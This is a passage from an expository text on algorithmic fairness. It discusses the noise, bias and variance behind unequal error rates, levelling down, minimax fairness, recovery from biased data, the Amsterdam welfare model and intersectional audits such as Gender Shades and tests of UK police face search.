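The first term shrinks as data accumulates and mostly reflects variance. The floor δ is the noise plus whatever bias remains. Suppose a model makes errors about 12% of the majority and 20% of a minority with 400 training examples. The 8-point gap could have either of these histories:

| Training examples from the minority | Minority's error if variance dominates | Minority's error if noise or bias dominates |
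|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,600 | 15% | 19% |
| 6,400 | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 18% |

A developer can draw the early part of the curve by training on random fractions of the existing data. If the curve is still falling steeply, more examples should help. If it has flattened, the developer can try a richer model, and if that doesn't reduce the error, what remains is probably noise. The developer can also estimate noise by checking how often outcomes differ among people with nearly identical features.

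Chen and colleagues trained a random forest on the 1994 income data without using sex as a feature. It missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, while its FPR was 3% for women and 11% for men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the FNR gap by 40%. But the fitted curves implied that even unlimited data would leave an FNR gap of about 4 points and an FPR gap of about 8, as large as the existing FPR gap. The estimated noise was also higher for men (10% to 19%) than for women (4% to 7%), which suggests that more data wouldn't equalise the error rates.

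The extrapolated figures are rough, since it is hard to tell from small samples where a curve will flatten. The search for missing features produced a more specific finding. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men, in which case finer job categories might help.

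A small group can have the lowest error rate. When the same researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital, the model made the fewest errors, proportionally, for Hispanic patients, who made up 3% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients. The error rate for Black patients was much higher than for Hispanic patients, although the two groups died at nearly the same rate. Among patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so a hospital that wanted to collect better data could start with those patients.

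If the noise differs between groups, even the best possible classifier will have different error rates for them. The developer can then record new features, or equalise the error rates by adding bias or variance to the predictions for the group that is easier to predict.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods default to the second option. The methods are designed to find the most accurate classifier with a small enough gap, without requiring that any group benefit.

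Cancer screening is one of their examples, and some invented numbers show why the default matters. Two groups have 10,000 patients each, of whom 100 have cancer. The screening tool finds 90 of the cancers in group A and 75 in group B, and its FPR is 5% in both. The hospital can equalise the TPR by moving either group's threshold:

| Change | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
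| Raise B's TPR to 90%, which raises its FPR to 12% | 15 fewer | 693 more | 678 more |
| Lower A's TPR to 75%, which lowers its FPR to 2% | 15 more | 297 fewer | 282 fewer |

Software that maximises accuracy will equalise TPRs by missing 15 more cancers in group A, because accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary follow-up test. In this example, raising B's TPR is better only if a missed cancer counts for more than 33 false alarms. Many doctors would accept that ratio, but somebody has to enter it into the software. Some levelling down therefore comes from a badly chosen loss function rather than from requiring equality.

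Large neural networks have a further problem, which Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, demonstrated on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained networks to recognise 13 attributes, such as glasses or a smile, and compared people labelled male with everyone else. One method adds a penalty to the training loss for any difference in average score between the two groups among people who have the attribute. Averaged over the attributes, the penalty had these effects:

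| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TPR gap | 12.5 points | 3.8 points |
| TPR, better-served group | 73.9% | 56.1% |
| TPR, worse-served group | 61.3% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy, better-served group | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, worse-served group | 90.1% | 87.9% |

The penalty removed 70% of the TPR gap, but the network became worse at finding the attribute in both groups. Overall accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.1%, so a paper that reported only accuracy and the gap would make the penalty appear to improve fairness with little loss of accuracy.

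The split into noise, bias and variance explains this. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so both groups already have a true positive rate near 100% on those images and a constraint has almost nothing to equalise. The gap appears only on new images and is nearly all variance. A penalty calculated on the training images can't shift errors from one group to the other, but it can disturb training enough to make the network worse for both groups.

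Whether a method levels down can depend on which rate is measured. Zietlow and colleagues tested a network that shares most of its layers between the groups but has a separate final layer for each. Compared with its own baseline, the network raised the TPR from 57% to 66% in the worse-served group and from 72% to 76% in the better-served one, while accuracy fell by about 0.6 points in each. Zietlow and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge by accuracy, but someone screening for a disease might welcome the higher TPR.

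Their own method, which tries to reduce the variance by generating synthetic photographs of whichever group has the lowest accuracy, showed the opposite pattern. The worse-served group's accuracy rose slightly, from 90.1% to 90.4%, but its TPR fell by 1.6 points and the TPR gap grew. The method did better when it treated people with and without the attribute as separate groups within each sex. In a test on 32 attributes, the accuracy of the worst of these four groups rose from 62% to 68% and the TPR gap fell from 22 points to 12, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

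### When equality itself is the point

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose replacing equal rates with minimum rate constraints, which require every group's rate to reach an acceptable level. If the hospital had to find at least 85% of cancers in each group, it would have to improve screening in group B and would have no reason to change it in group A. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a hospital could set it so low that no group's screening has to improve.

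Defenders of equality have several replies to the levelling-down objection, the simplest being that people can value other things as well. Someone who cares about both equality and health can insist on equal rates and choose the equal arrangement that misses the fewest cancers. This reply works when the hospital can improve screening in group B, but not when B's rate is already as good as the available features allow.

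Another reply is that institutions have a duty to treat people equally, whether or not doing so makes the world better. On this view, people can object to unequal treatment even if equal treatment would leave no one healthier. That would explain why people object to unequal errors even when correcting them has drawbacks. But the duty doesn't obviously outweigh the complaint of a patient in group A whose cancer the hospital could have found.

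Both sides often assume, as does most research on fair machine learning, that equality is a matter of distributing benefits such as opportunities. Kong (2025) criticises this assumption in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, arguing that it also matters whether people relate to each other as equals, and that a system can be wrong because it reinforces a social hierarchy. If police stop innocent members of one ethnic group far more often than others, the stops may mark that group as suspect, which is a harm beyond the lost time. Equality might then have value even if innocent people in that group were stopped just as often as before, though stopping more innocent people from other groups would still be a strange first choice.

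When people compete for a fixed number of places, equalising error rates isn't levelling down, because the places one group loses go to someone else. Suppose an employer has 100 interviews to offer and good information only about group A. It interviews 60 qualified people from A, 30 qualified people from B and 10 unqualified people. If it ignores some of what it knows about A, it might interview 42 qualified people from each group and 16 unqualified people. Accuracy falls, but 12 more qualified people from B get an interview. In medical screening, by contrast, a missed diagnosis in one group doesn't by itself produce a diagnosis in another.

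### Minimising the worst group's error

Minimax fairness drops the demand for equality and looks after whichever group has the highest error rate. It chooses the classifier *h* that achieves

min over *h* of the largest err(*h*, *g*) among the groups *g*.

A change that harms a better-served group without helping the worst-off one can never improve this objective. Consider three classifiers, two groups of equal size, and base rates of 50%. To keep the example simple, each classifier's FPR and FNR are equal within a group, so one figure describes both:

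| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 5% | 20% | **12.5%** |
| Classifier 2 | 11% | **16%** | 13.5% |
| Classifier 3 | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Maximising accuracy selects classifier 1, and minimax fairness selects classifier 2. Equalised odds selects classifier 3, even though classifier 2 makes fewer mistakes than classifier 3 in both groups.

Developers can't usually list every possible classifier, so they need a training method. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, reduce the problem to repeated ordinary training with a weight on each group, in much the same way as the game between classifiers and prices in the previous section:

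1. Train the classifier with the lowest weighted error.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · error), where η sets the size of the step, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Repeat, and then use a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds.

The example starts with equal weights, and the first round selects classifier 1. If η is 5, B's weight then rises from 0.50 to 0.68, because B's error is 15 points higher than the other group's. The weighted error becomes 15.2% for classifier 1 and 14.4% for classifier 2, so the second round selects classifier 2. B's weight keeps rising, but classifier 3 is never selected because it is worse for both groups. After 100 rounds, the mixture contains one copy of classifier 1 and 99 of classifier 2, and B's error is 16.04%.

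Diana and colleagues can apply the same method to the FPR or FNR instead of the overall error, and can relax the goal to lose less overall accuracy. They report data sets on which minimax fairness was strictly better than equalising errors. But minimising only the highest group FNR is a bad idea, because a classifier that labels everyone positive has an FNR of zero in every group.

The minimax objective can also permit much higher error rates for everyone outside the worst-off group. Suppose the outcome is so unpredictable in one group that every classifier misclassifies 40% of its members. A classifier with a 5% error rate in the other groups then scores the same on the objective as one with 30%. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) adds the condition that no other available classifier may be better for one group without being worse for another. This rules out the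 30% classifier, but it would still allow one that lowered the worst group's error from 40% to 39.9% while raising everyone else's from 5% to 30%. Anyone who finds that trade absurd needs to set a tolerance or explicitly weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

A small group may also appear worst off in a data set only by chance, so its weight should depend on data that the classifier didn't train on.

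### Limits on the ratio between groups

How much accuracy must equality cost? Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, derives lower bounds from the ratio between two groups' error rates. Let *a** be the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve in group B with the recorded features, and let ε be everyone else's error rate divided by B's. If ε is at most 1, then

overall error ≥ ε · *a**.

If ε is greater than 1, the right-hand side is also multiplied by the share of people outside group B.

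B's error is at least *a**, and everyone else's is ε times B's, so when ε is at most 1, no group's error can be below ε · *a**. Suppose B is 10% of the population with a minimum error of 20%, while the minimum for everyone else is 5%. Without a parity requirement, the best rule misclassifies 6.5% of people. Exact parity (ε = 1) raises the error to at least 20% in both groups, however small B is. If B were only 1% of the population, the minimum overall error would be 5.15% without parity and still 20% with it.

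This general form of the levelling-down problem applies to any non-negative cost, not only to classification errors. The bound depends entirely on *a**, which new features might reduce. If the current model is worse than the best possible one, the bound doesn't prevent a developer from improving the results for one group without harming another. The paper presents equalised odds as a special case, but its formula for the FNR divides by the whole group instead of by the people in it with a positive outcome. The bound applies to the FNR only if everyone with a negative outcome is left out.

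A companion theorem replaces *a** with the lowest error in group B that the chosen type of model can achieve. The loss of accuracy from parity then includes the effect of the model's bias as well as noise, and a richer model can reduce that loss.

The remaining theorem concerns finite data and supports much less than the paper claims. It assumes that a perfect rule exists, and divides the people outside group B into at least twice as many types as there are training examples. A coin toss decides each type's outcome. At least half of the types never appear in the training data, and any learner gets half of those wrong on average, so the error outside B averages at least 25%. Since B's error can't exceed 100%, the ratio of the error outside B to the error in B averages at least 1/4.

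But exact equality gives a ratio of 1, which also satisfies "at least 1/4", so the result doesn't prove that a gap must exist. Than also concludes that strict relative fairness can require exponentially more data. That conclusion depends on a floor *c*, which the ratio uses in place of B's error when B's error is very small. The bound is that the worst-case error is at least *c*/4 times the share of people outside B, for any *c* between 0 and 1. Neither the learner nor its error depends on *c*, so setting *c* to 1 gives the strongest version. That version amounts to the familiar fact that nobody can learn arbitrary outcomes for types of people they have never seen, with or without a fairness constraint.

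### When a constraint makes the classifier more accurate

All of these drawbacks depend on the data recording outcomes correctly. If the data are wrong, accuracy on them is the wrong target, and a fairness constraint can improve real decisions. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that equal opportunity can recover the best classifier from severely biased training data.

Suppose 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B apply for a job, and half of each group are qualified. The features show who is qualified, but performance is partly luck, so 10% of the qualified people do badly and 10% of the unqualified do well. The best rule in both groups is to accept the qualified. Now suppose that 95% of the people in group B who did well are missing from the records, perhaps because the employer seldom hired or kept them. The records for B contain:

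| Group B | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 45 of 900 remain | 100 |
| Unqualified | 5 of 100 remain | 900 |

Among the qualified people in B who are still in the data, failures outnumber successes by more than two to one. Ordinary training therefore rejects everyone in B, which gives 50 recorded errors instead of 105.

If the classifier accepts the qualified, it satisfies equal opportunity, because its TPR is 90% in both groups (3,600 of 4,000 in A and 45 of 50 in B). The missing records don't affect B's TPR because they are a random selection of the people who did well. If the classifier rejects everyone in B, its TPR there is zero, so it must also reject everyone in A to satisfy the constraint. Rejecting everyone in both groups would prevent 55 errors in B but add 3,200 in A. The most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint therefore accepts qualified people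 from both groups, which is also the best rule for the real population.

Suppose nobody is missing, but 95% of the successes in group B are recorded as failures. Accepting the qualified is still the correct rule. Its TPR in B is still 90%, and equal opportunity still recovers it. Equalised odds forbids it, because 955 of the 1,950 recorded failures in B are now qualified people, so the rule has an FPR of 49% in B, compared with 10% in A.

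The result depends on two strong assumptions: the best classifier must satisfy equal opportunity in the real population, and the bias must affect successful members of B at random. If an employer mostly lost the records of successful women with children, for instance, the women left in the data would have a different TPR and the argument would fail. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to any data distribution and any type of model, provided that the best classifier of that type is fair and robust and the bias satisfies certain conditions. An organisation can rarely check these conditions from the biased data alone, so the theorem is mainly a reason not to assume that every loss of measured accuracy is a real loss.

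### What happens to borrowers afterwards

An error rate describes one round of decisions, but a loan also changes the borrower's record for the next round. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study how lending rules affect a group's average credit score. In their simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. For someone who repays with probability *p*, the expected change is

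75 · *p* − 150 · (1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment needs *p* to be at least 80%. Applicants between these two limits would on average benefit from loans that the lender doesn't want to make.

Take an invented group of 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 300 have a 70% chance and 500 have a 40% chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first. If equal opportunity requires it to match another group's TPR, the effect on this group's average score depends on how high that TPR is:

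| TPR in this group | People approved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 31% (no constraint) | 200 | +10.5 |
| 66% | 500 | +12.8 |
| 75% | 631 | +4.9 |
| 90% | 853 | −8.4 |

Matching a TPR of 66% helps the group. At 75%, its average score still rises, but by less than it would without a fairness rule. At 90%, the lender approves so many people who can't repay that the average falls. Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that equal opportunity and statistical parity can each lead to any of these three results, and that neither is always better for the disadvantaged group.

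The model covers a single round of lending and counts only a loan's effect on credit scores, not what the borrower did with the money. It also assumes that the lender knows the true chances of repayment. If the scores underestimate a group's chances, more of its rejected applicants could have repaid than the scores suggest, and a rule that increases lending is more likely to help the group.

### When decisions change the outcomes

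Successful use of a classifier can also make its error rates unequal. Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. The invented groups A and B from the first section both had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. Suppose the positive outcome is a serious illness, and the hospital now treats everyone the classifier flags. The treatment prevents half of the illnesses among the flagged people in each group.

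| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and became ill | 200 | 80 |
| Flagged and stayed well | 300 | 240 |
| Not flagged and became ill | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged and stayed well | 400 | 640 |
| TPR | 67% | 67% |
| FPR | 43% | 27% |

An auditor would find a new FPR gap of 16 points, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The extra "false positives" are people whom the treatment kept from becoming ill, and group A has more of them because more people in A were going to become ill. A hospital that responded by flagging fewer people in A would deny some of them a treatment that works. To compare error rates properly, the hospital would need to estimate who would have become ill without treatment, for instance by using data from before it adopted the classifier.

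### New hospitals

A classifier with equal error rates at one site can have unequal rates at another. Suppose a tool detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones in every group. At the hospital that developed it, half of each group's cases are severe, so the TPR is 77.5% in both groups. At a second hospital, only a fifth of one group's cases are severe, perhaps because a local screening programme finds them earlier. That group's TPR falls to 67%, while the other's stays at 77.5%.

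*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published in Nature Medicine in 2024) examined how often such changes undo a correction. It covers chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans, but concentrates on X-rays, for which it has data from several hospital systems. Neural networks can detect a patient's age, sex and race from these images, and may use these traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Networks that encoded this information more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups.

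Methods that discourage such shortcuts reduced the gaps for new patients at the original hospital, often with little loss of overall performance. But the networks with the smallest gaps there often did not have the smallest gaps at other hospitals, even though diagnostic performance at the original hospital was a good guide to performance at the others. Choosing a network that encoded little demographic information was a better way to keep the gaps small elsewhere.

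That finding helps a developer who has no data from the new hospital, but it describes a tendency and can't guarantee equal error rates. In the example of mild and severe cases, a gap appears even though the tool doesn't use group membership. A hospital that adopts a tool therefore has to measure the error rates on its own patients, and measure them again if the mix of patients changes.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

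Amsterdam corrected a model for bias and then tested it on real people. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The model, called Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for investigation into possible mistakes or fraud. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and treat them more fairly than its caseworkers did. The developers trained the model on past investigations and left out nationality, sex and age.

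The original version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training records to correct this, and the gap largely disappeared in their tests. The city then ran a live pilot of the model on new applications in 2023.

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men. It also selected more applications for investigation than the caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the ones that needed it. The city abandoned the project.

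One short pilot can't establish why the gap changed direction. The developers may have overcorrected, the new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, or chance may have played a part. The training data also had the selective labels problem because they covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, and reweighting couldn't supply the missing records. The pilot revealed the problem before the city had adopted the model permanently, but it led to unnecessary investigations of some people who applied during those months.

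## Intersections that single-attribute checks miss

The figures from Amsterdam's pilot compare Dutch applicants with others, and women with men, but they don't show how the model treated Dutch women. Researchers call a group defined by two or more attributes an intersectional group. A classifier can have equal error rates across the groups defined by each attribute separately and still misclassify every member of an intersectional group.

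### Equal on each attribute, unequal on both

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by sex and, within each sex, by race. A classifier accepts exactly the Black men and the white women:

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

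Suppose that half of the people in each of the four cells are qualified. The classifier ignores qualifications, so the acceptance rates in the table are also the TPRs and FPRs. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all hold between the sexes and between the races. Yet the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man, however well qualified. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though in a classifier it can also happen by accident.

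As with base rates, a group's error rate lies between the highest and lowest rates of its subgroups. The largest gap between intersections is therefore at least as large as the largest gap between the sexes or between the races, and it can be much larger.

The underlying idea comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), Kimberlé Crenshaw discussed a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in seniority-based layoffs. The court saw no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired white women before 1964, and it refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim. Crenshaw argued that a law that considers one attribute at a time protects Black women only when their experience matches that of white women or Black men.

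### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found large intersectional gaps in commercial software. They tested three products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. These were the error rates:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
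| All men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Checking sex and skin type separately would have revealed a problem but obscured who was affected. Face++, for example, misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of those it misclassified were women. It was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men.

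All three companies released new versions within about seven months. Raji and Buolamwini retested them in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements. The retest used the same photographs as the first study, so it can't show how well the new versions worked on other faces. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft began withdrawing its gender classifier in 2022.

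*Gender Shades* also prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start assessing demographic differences in face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Face recognition software has to identify a person, not just guess their sex. In its first such report, in December 2019, NIST covered 189 algorithms and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. When algorithms searched American police photographs, Black women tended to have the most false positives, though some algorithms had no such gap. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic disparities persist in NIST's latest results for one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show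 the same person.

### Face search by British police

British police forces make about 25,000 face searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million searchable photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software compares a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV or a phone, with these photographs and lists the most similar ones. A trained operator and then an investigator are supposed to check each possible match.

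The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025, tested this software with photographs of 401 volunteers. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 photographs, nearly all from police custody, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer wasn't in the database, so any match above the threshold was a false positive. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the other searches that returned the right person.

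At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The 5.5% is an average of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

| | FPR at 0.75 | FPR at 0.80 | FPR at 0.85 | TPR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
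| Black men | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The test included only 60 Black women and 51 Black men, but the gap between them at 0.80 is too large to plausibly be chance. Its size is less certain. The standard error for Black women is 2.6 points, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. That standard error is roughly twice what the usual formula gives for so many separate searches, probably because several photographs of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together.

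Sex doesn't have the same effect in every ethnic group. At 0.80, Asian men had a higher false positive rate than Asian women, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. At 0.75, Asian women had the higher rate.

A false match harms someone in the database who looks like the suspect and usually belongs to the same demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory estimated which groups these people would come from if the suspects' pictures reflected recent arrests. Black women account for 1% of the arrests among these six groups, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 9% of the false top matches. White men account for 69% of the arrests and would make up 29% of those matches. The estimate assumes a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one is unlikely to have.

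### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year, since they received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

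That drop combines correct matches that the police lost with false ones that they avoided, so it doesn't show how much useful information they lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the FPR for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the overall TPR fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. The higher threshold probably loses more correct matches in practice, because CCTV pictures are worse than the volunteers' photographs, so correct matches are likely to get lower scores. A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives in the test but created a gap in the TPR, which was 98% for Asian volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

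The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office wrote that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. If this figure comes from the published test, the threshold was about 0.80 or lower, where the large gaps appear. In the same document, the Home Office describes the bias as limited to certain circumstances.

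The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only shortly before the government published the laboratory's report and was disappointed not to have been told earlier, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee the forces, said the lack of evidence of harm in individual cases was "more by luck than design". By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. In January 2026, retrospective face recognition contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man, according to the criminal justice writer Russell Webster.

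The government's main defence is that people check every match. The police inspectorate examined that safeguard and reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead, not evidence, and that some made too few further enquiries before acting on one (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week before the findings were published, the government had announced an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

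A newer algorithm from the company Idemia, intended for a national face-matching service, did much better. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that it found everyone and made no false matches in any group across a range of thresholds. This suggests that the police can have a tool that is both useful and fair, but a small test can miss errors. If the test again included 60 Black women and none had a false match, up to 6% of Black women could still be prone to one. Poor pictures could also cause errors that didn't appear in the test.

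### When a typical group has five deaths

The police test could detect the gap because the gap was very large and the laboratory had recruited volunteers from each group. Most audits have to use existing records. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) examined predictions of death for 4,400 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They divided the patients by five ethnic categories, two sexes and three types of insurance, which gave 30 intersections. The median intersection had about 45 patients, of whom 5 died, and the smallest had 9 patients.

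The TPR, here the share of deaths that the model predicted, was 80.5% for Black patients overall. Among Black women with Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65, the model predicted 17 of 18 deaths, or 94% (95% interval 74% to 99%). Among Black women in the "Other" insurance category, it predicted 2 of 5, or 40% (95% interval 12% to 77%).

This gap is a reason to collect more data but not yet proof of a real difference, because the two groups stand out among many possible comparisons. If they had been the only groups planned for comparison, the gap would be statistically significant, since chance would produce one this large only about 2% of the time. With five deaths, one patient changes the TPR by 20 points.

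The evidence is better for larger groups. The FPR was 28% for patients whose ethnicity the hospital recorded as "Other", but it ranged from 21% to 37% across four intersections within that category, each with at least 117 patients. That 16-point range is about twice what sampling error alone would typically produce, so some of the difference is probably real.

Al Noman and colleagues got these results from a model whose final layers they had retrained on equal numbers of patients from every intersection, so equal representation didn't produce equal error rates. It also required them to discard most of the available records in that step, because they could use no more patients from each intersection than the smallest one contained.

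More data would help, but estimating a TPR of about 80% to within 10 points takes roughly 60 deaths per group. The test set would have to grow to about 54,000 stays for the median intersection to include that many, and to far more for the smallest ones.

### Borrowing information from related groups

An auditor can also improve the estimate for a small group by using data from similar groups. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The estimate is a weighted average of the group's own rate and the rate of a larger group that contains it, with a weight on the group's own rate of

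*w* = τ² / (τ² + *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

Here *r* is the larger group's rate, *n* is the number of people used to calculate the small group's rate, and τ is the typical difference between the true rates of related groups. A group's own rate gets more weight when the group has more data.

Suppose the true TPRs of intersections among Black patients typically differ from the overall 80.5% by 10 points. The two groups of Black women then have these estimates:

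| | Medicare | Other insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 18 | 5 |
| Observed TPR | 94% | 40% |
| Weight on the group's own rate | 53% | 24% |
| Pooled estimate | 88% | 71% |

Pooling shrinks the gap from 54 points to 17. The result depends heavily on τ, which the auditor has to either assume or estimate from the same sparse data.

A simpler method adds a few imaginary people to every group. If a classifier accepts *k* of a group's *n* members, the estimated acceptance rate is (*k* + α)/(*n* + 2α), where the auditor chooses α. This avoids rates of zero, which would make any ratio between groups infinite. But Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, warn that for small groups α almost entirely determines the result. If the classifier accepts none of a group's three members, the estimate is 20% when α is 1 and 3% when α is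 0.1. A group with no records gets an estimate of 50%, so it looks neither favoured nor disfavoured, even if the classifier treats it worst.

Pooling can also hide the gaps that an intersectional audit is meant to find. In the police test, the overall FPR at 0.80 was 2.7%. It was 2.8 points higher for Black volunteers and 1.2 points lower for men. Adding these effects gives an estimate of 4.3% for Black men, about ten times their observed rate, and 6.6% for Black women, well below their observed 9.9%. In the example by Kearns and colleagues, the same method predicts an acceptance rate of 50% for Black women, whom the classifier never accepts. A better statistical model allows each intersection's rate to differ from this additive estimate, but estimating the difference requires data from that intersection.

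### Bounds from single-attribute gaps

Single-attribute rates are easier to measure because their groups are larger. Molina and Loiseau ask how much those rates can reveal about the intersections. They compare two groups *a* and *a*′ by the logarithm of a ratio:

*u* = |log( Pr(*Ŷ* = *y* | *a*) / Pr(*Ŷ* = *y* | *a*′) )|.

This measure is zero if both groups receive classification *y* equally often, and about 0.69 if one group receives it twice as often as the other. The focus is on statistical parity, but the approach extends to error rates.

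They prove that the largest intersectional gap for a given classification is the sum of the largest gaps for the separate attributes if the attributes are unrelated to each other, both in the population and among people who receive that classification. The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so adding the gaps multiplies the ratios. Under these conditions, if one sex were 1.5 times as likely as the other to receive a classification, and one race 1.5 times as likely as the other, the largest ratio between intersectional groups would be 2.25.

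Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data almost never satisfy these conditions. For yes-or-no classifiers, the conditions can hold exactly only if at most one of the attributes is related to the classification. Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of men, 60% of white people and 50% of everyone. Men and white people are then each 1.2 times as likely as average to be accepted and 0.8 times as likely to be rejected. Under the two conditions, white men would have an acceptance rate of 0.5 · 1.2 · 1.2 = 72% and a rejection rate of 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.8 = 32%, which add up to an impossible 104%. The conditions can come close to holding when positive classifications are rare. If the classifier accepted only 2% of people, and men and white people were still each 1.2 times as likely as average to be accepted, the total would be 100.1%.

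The gerrymandering example violates the second condition because sex determines race among accepted people, even though the two are unrelated in the population. The gap between intersections is infinite, although both single-attribute gaps are zero.

For cases where the conditions fail, the paper provides a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

*u* ≤ 2√2 · *s*/√δ + the sum of the single-attribute gaps.

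*s* is zero when both conditions hold and otherwise reflects how strongly the attributes are related. With δ at 5%, the first term is 12.6 times *s*, so even an *s* of 0.1 would allow a ratio between groups 3.5 times as large as the single-attribute gaps imply. The bound is therefore reassuring when it is small but not very informative when it is large.

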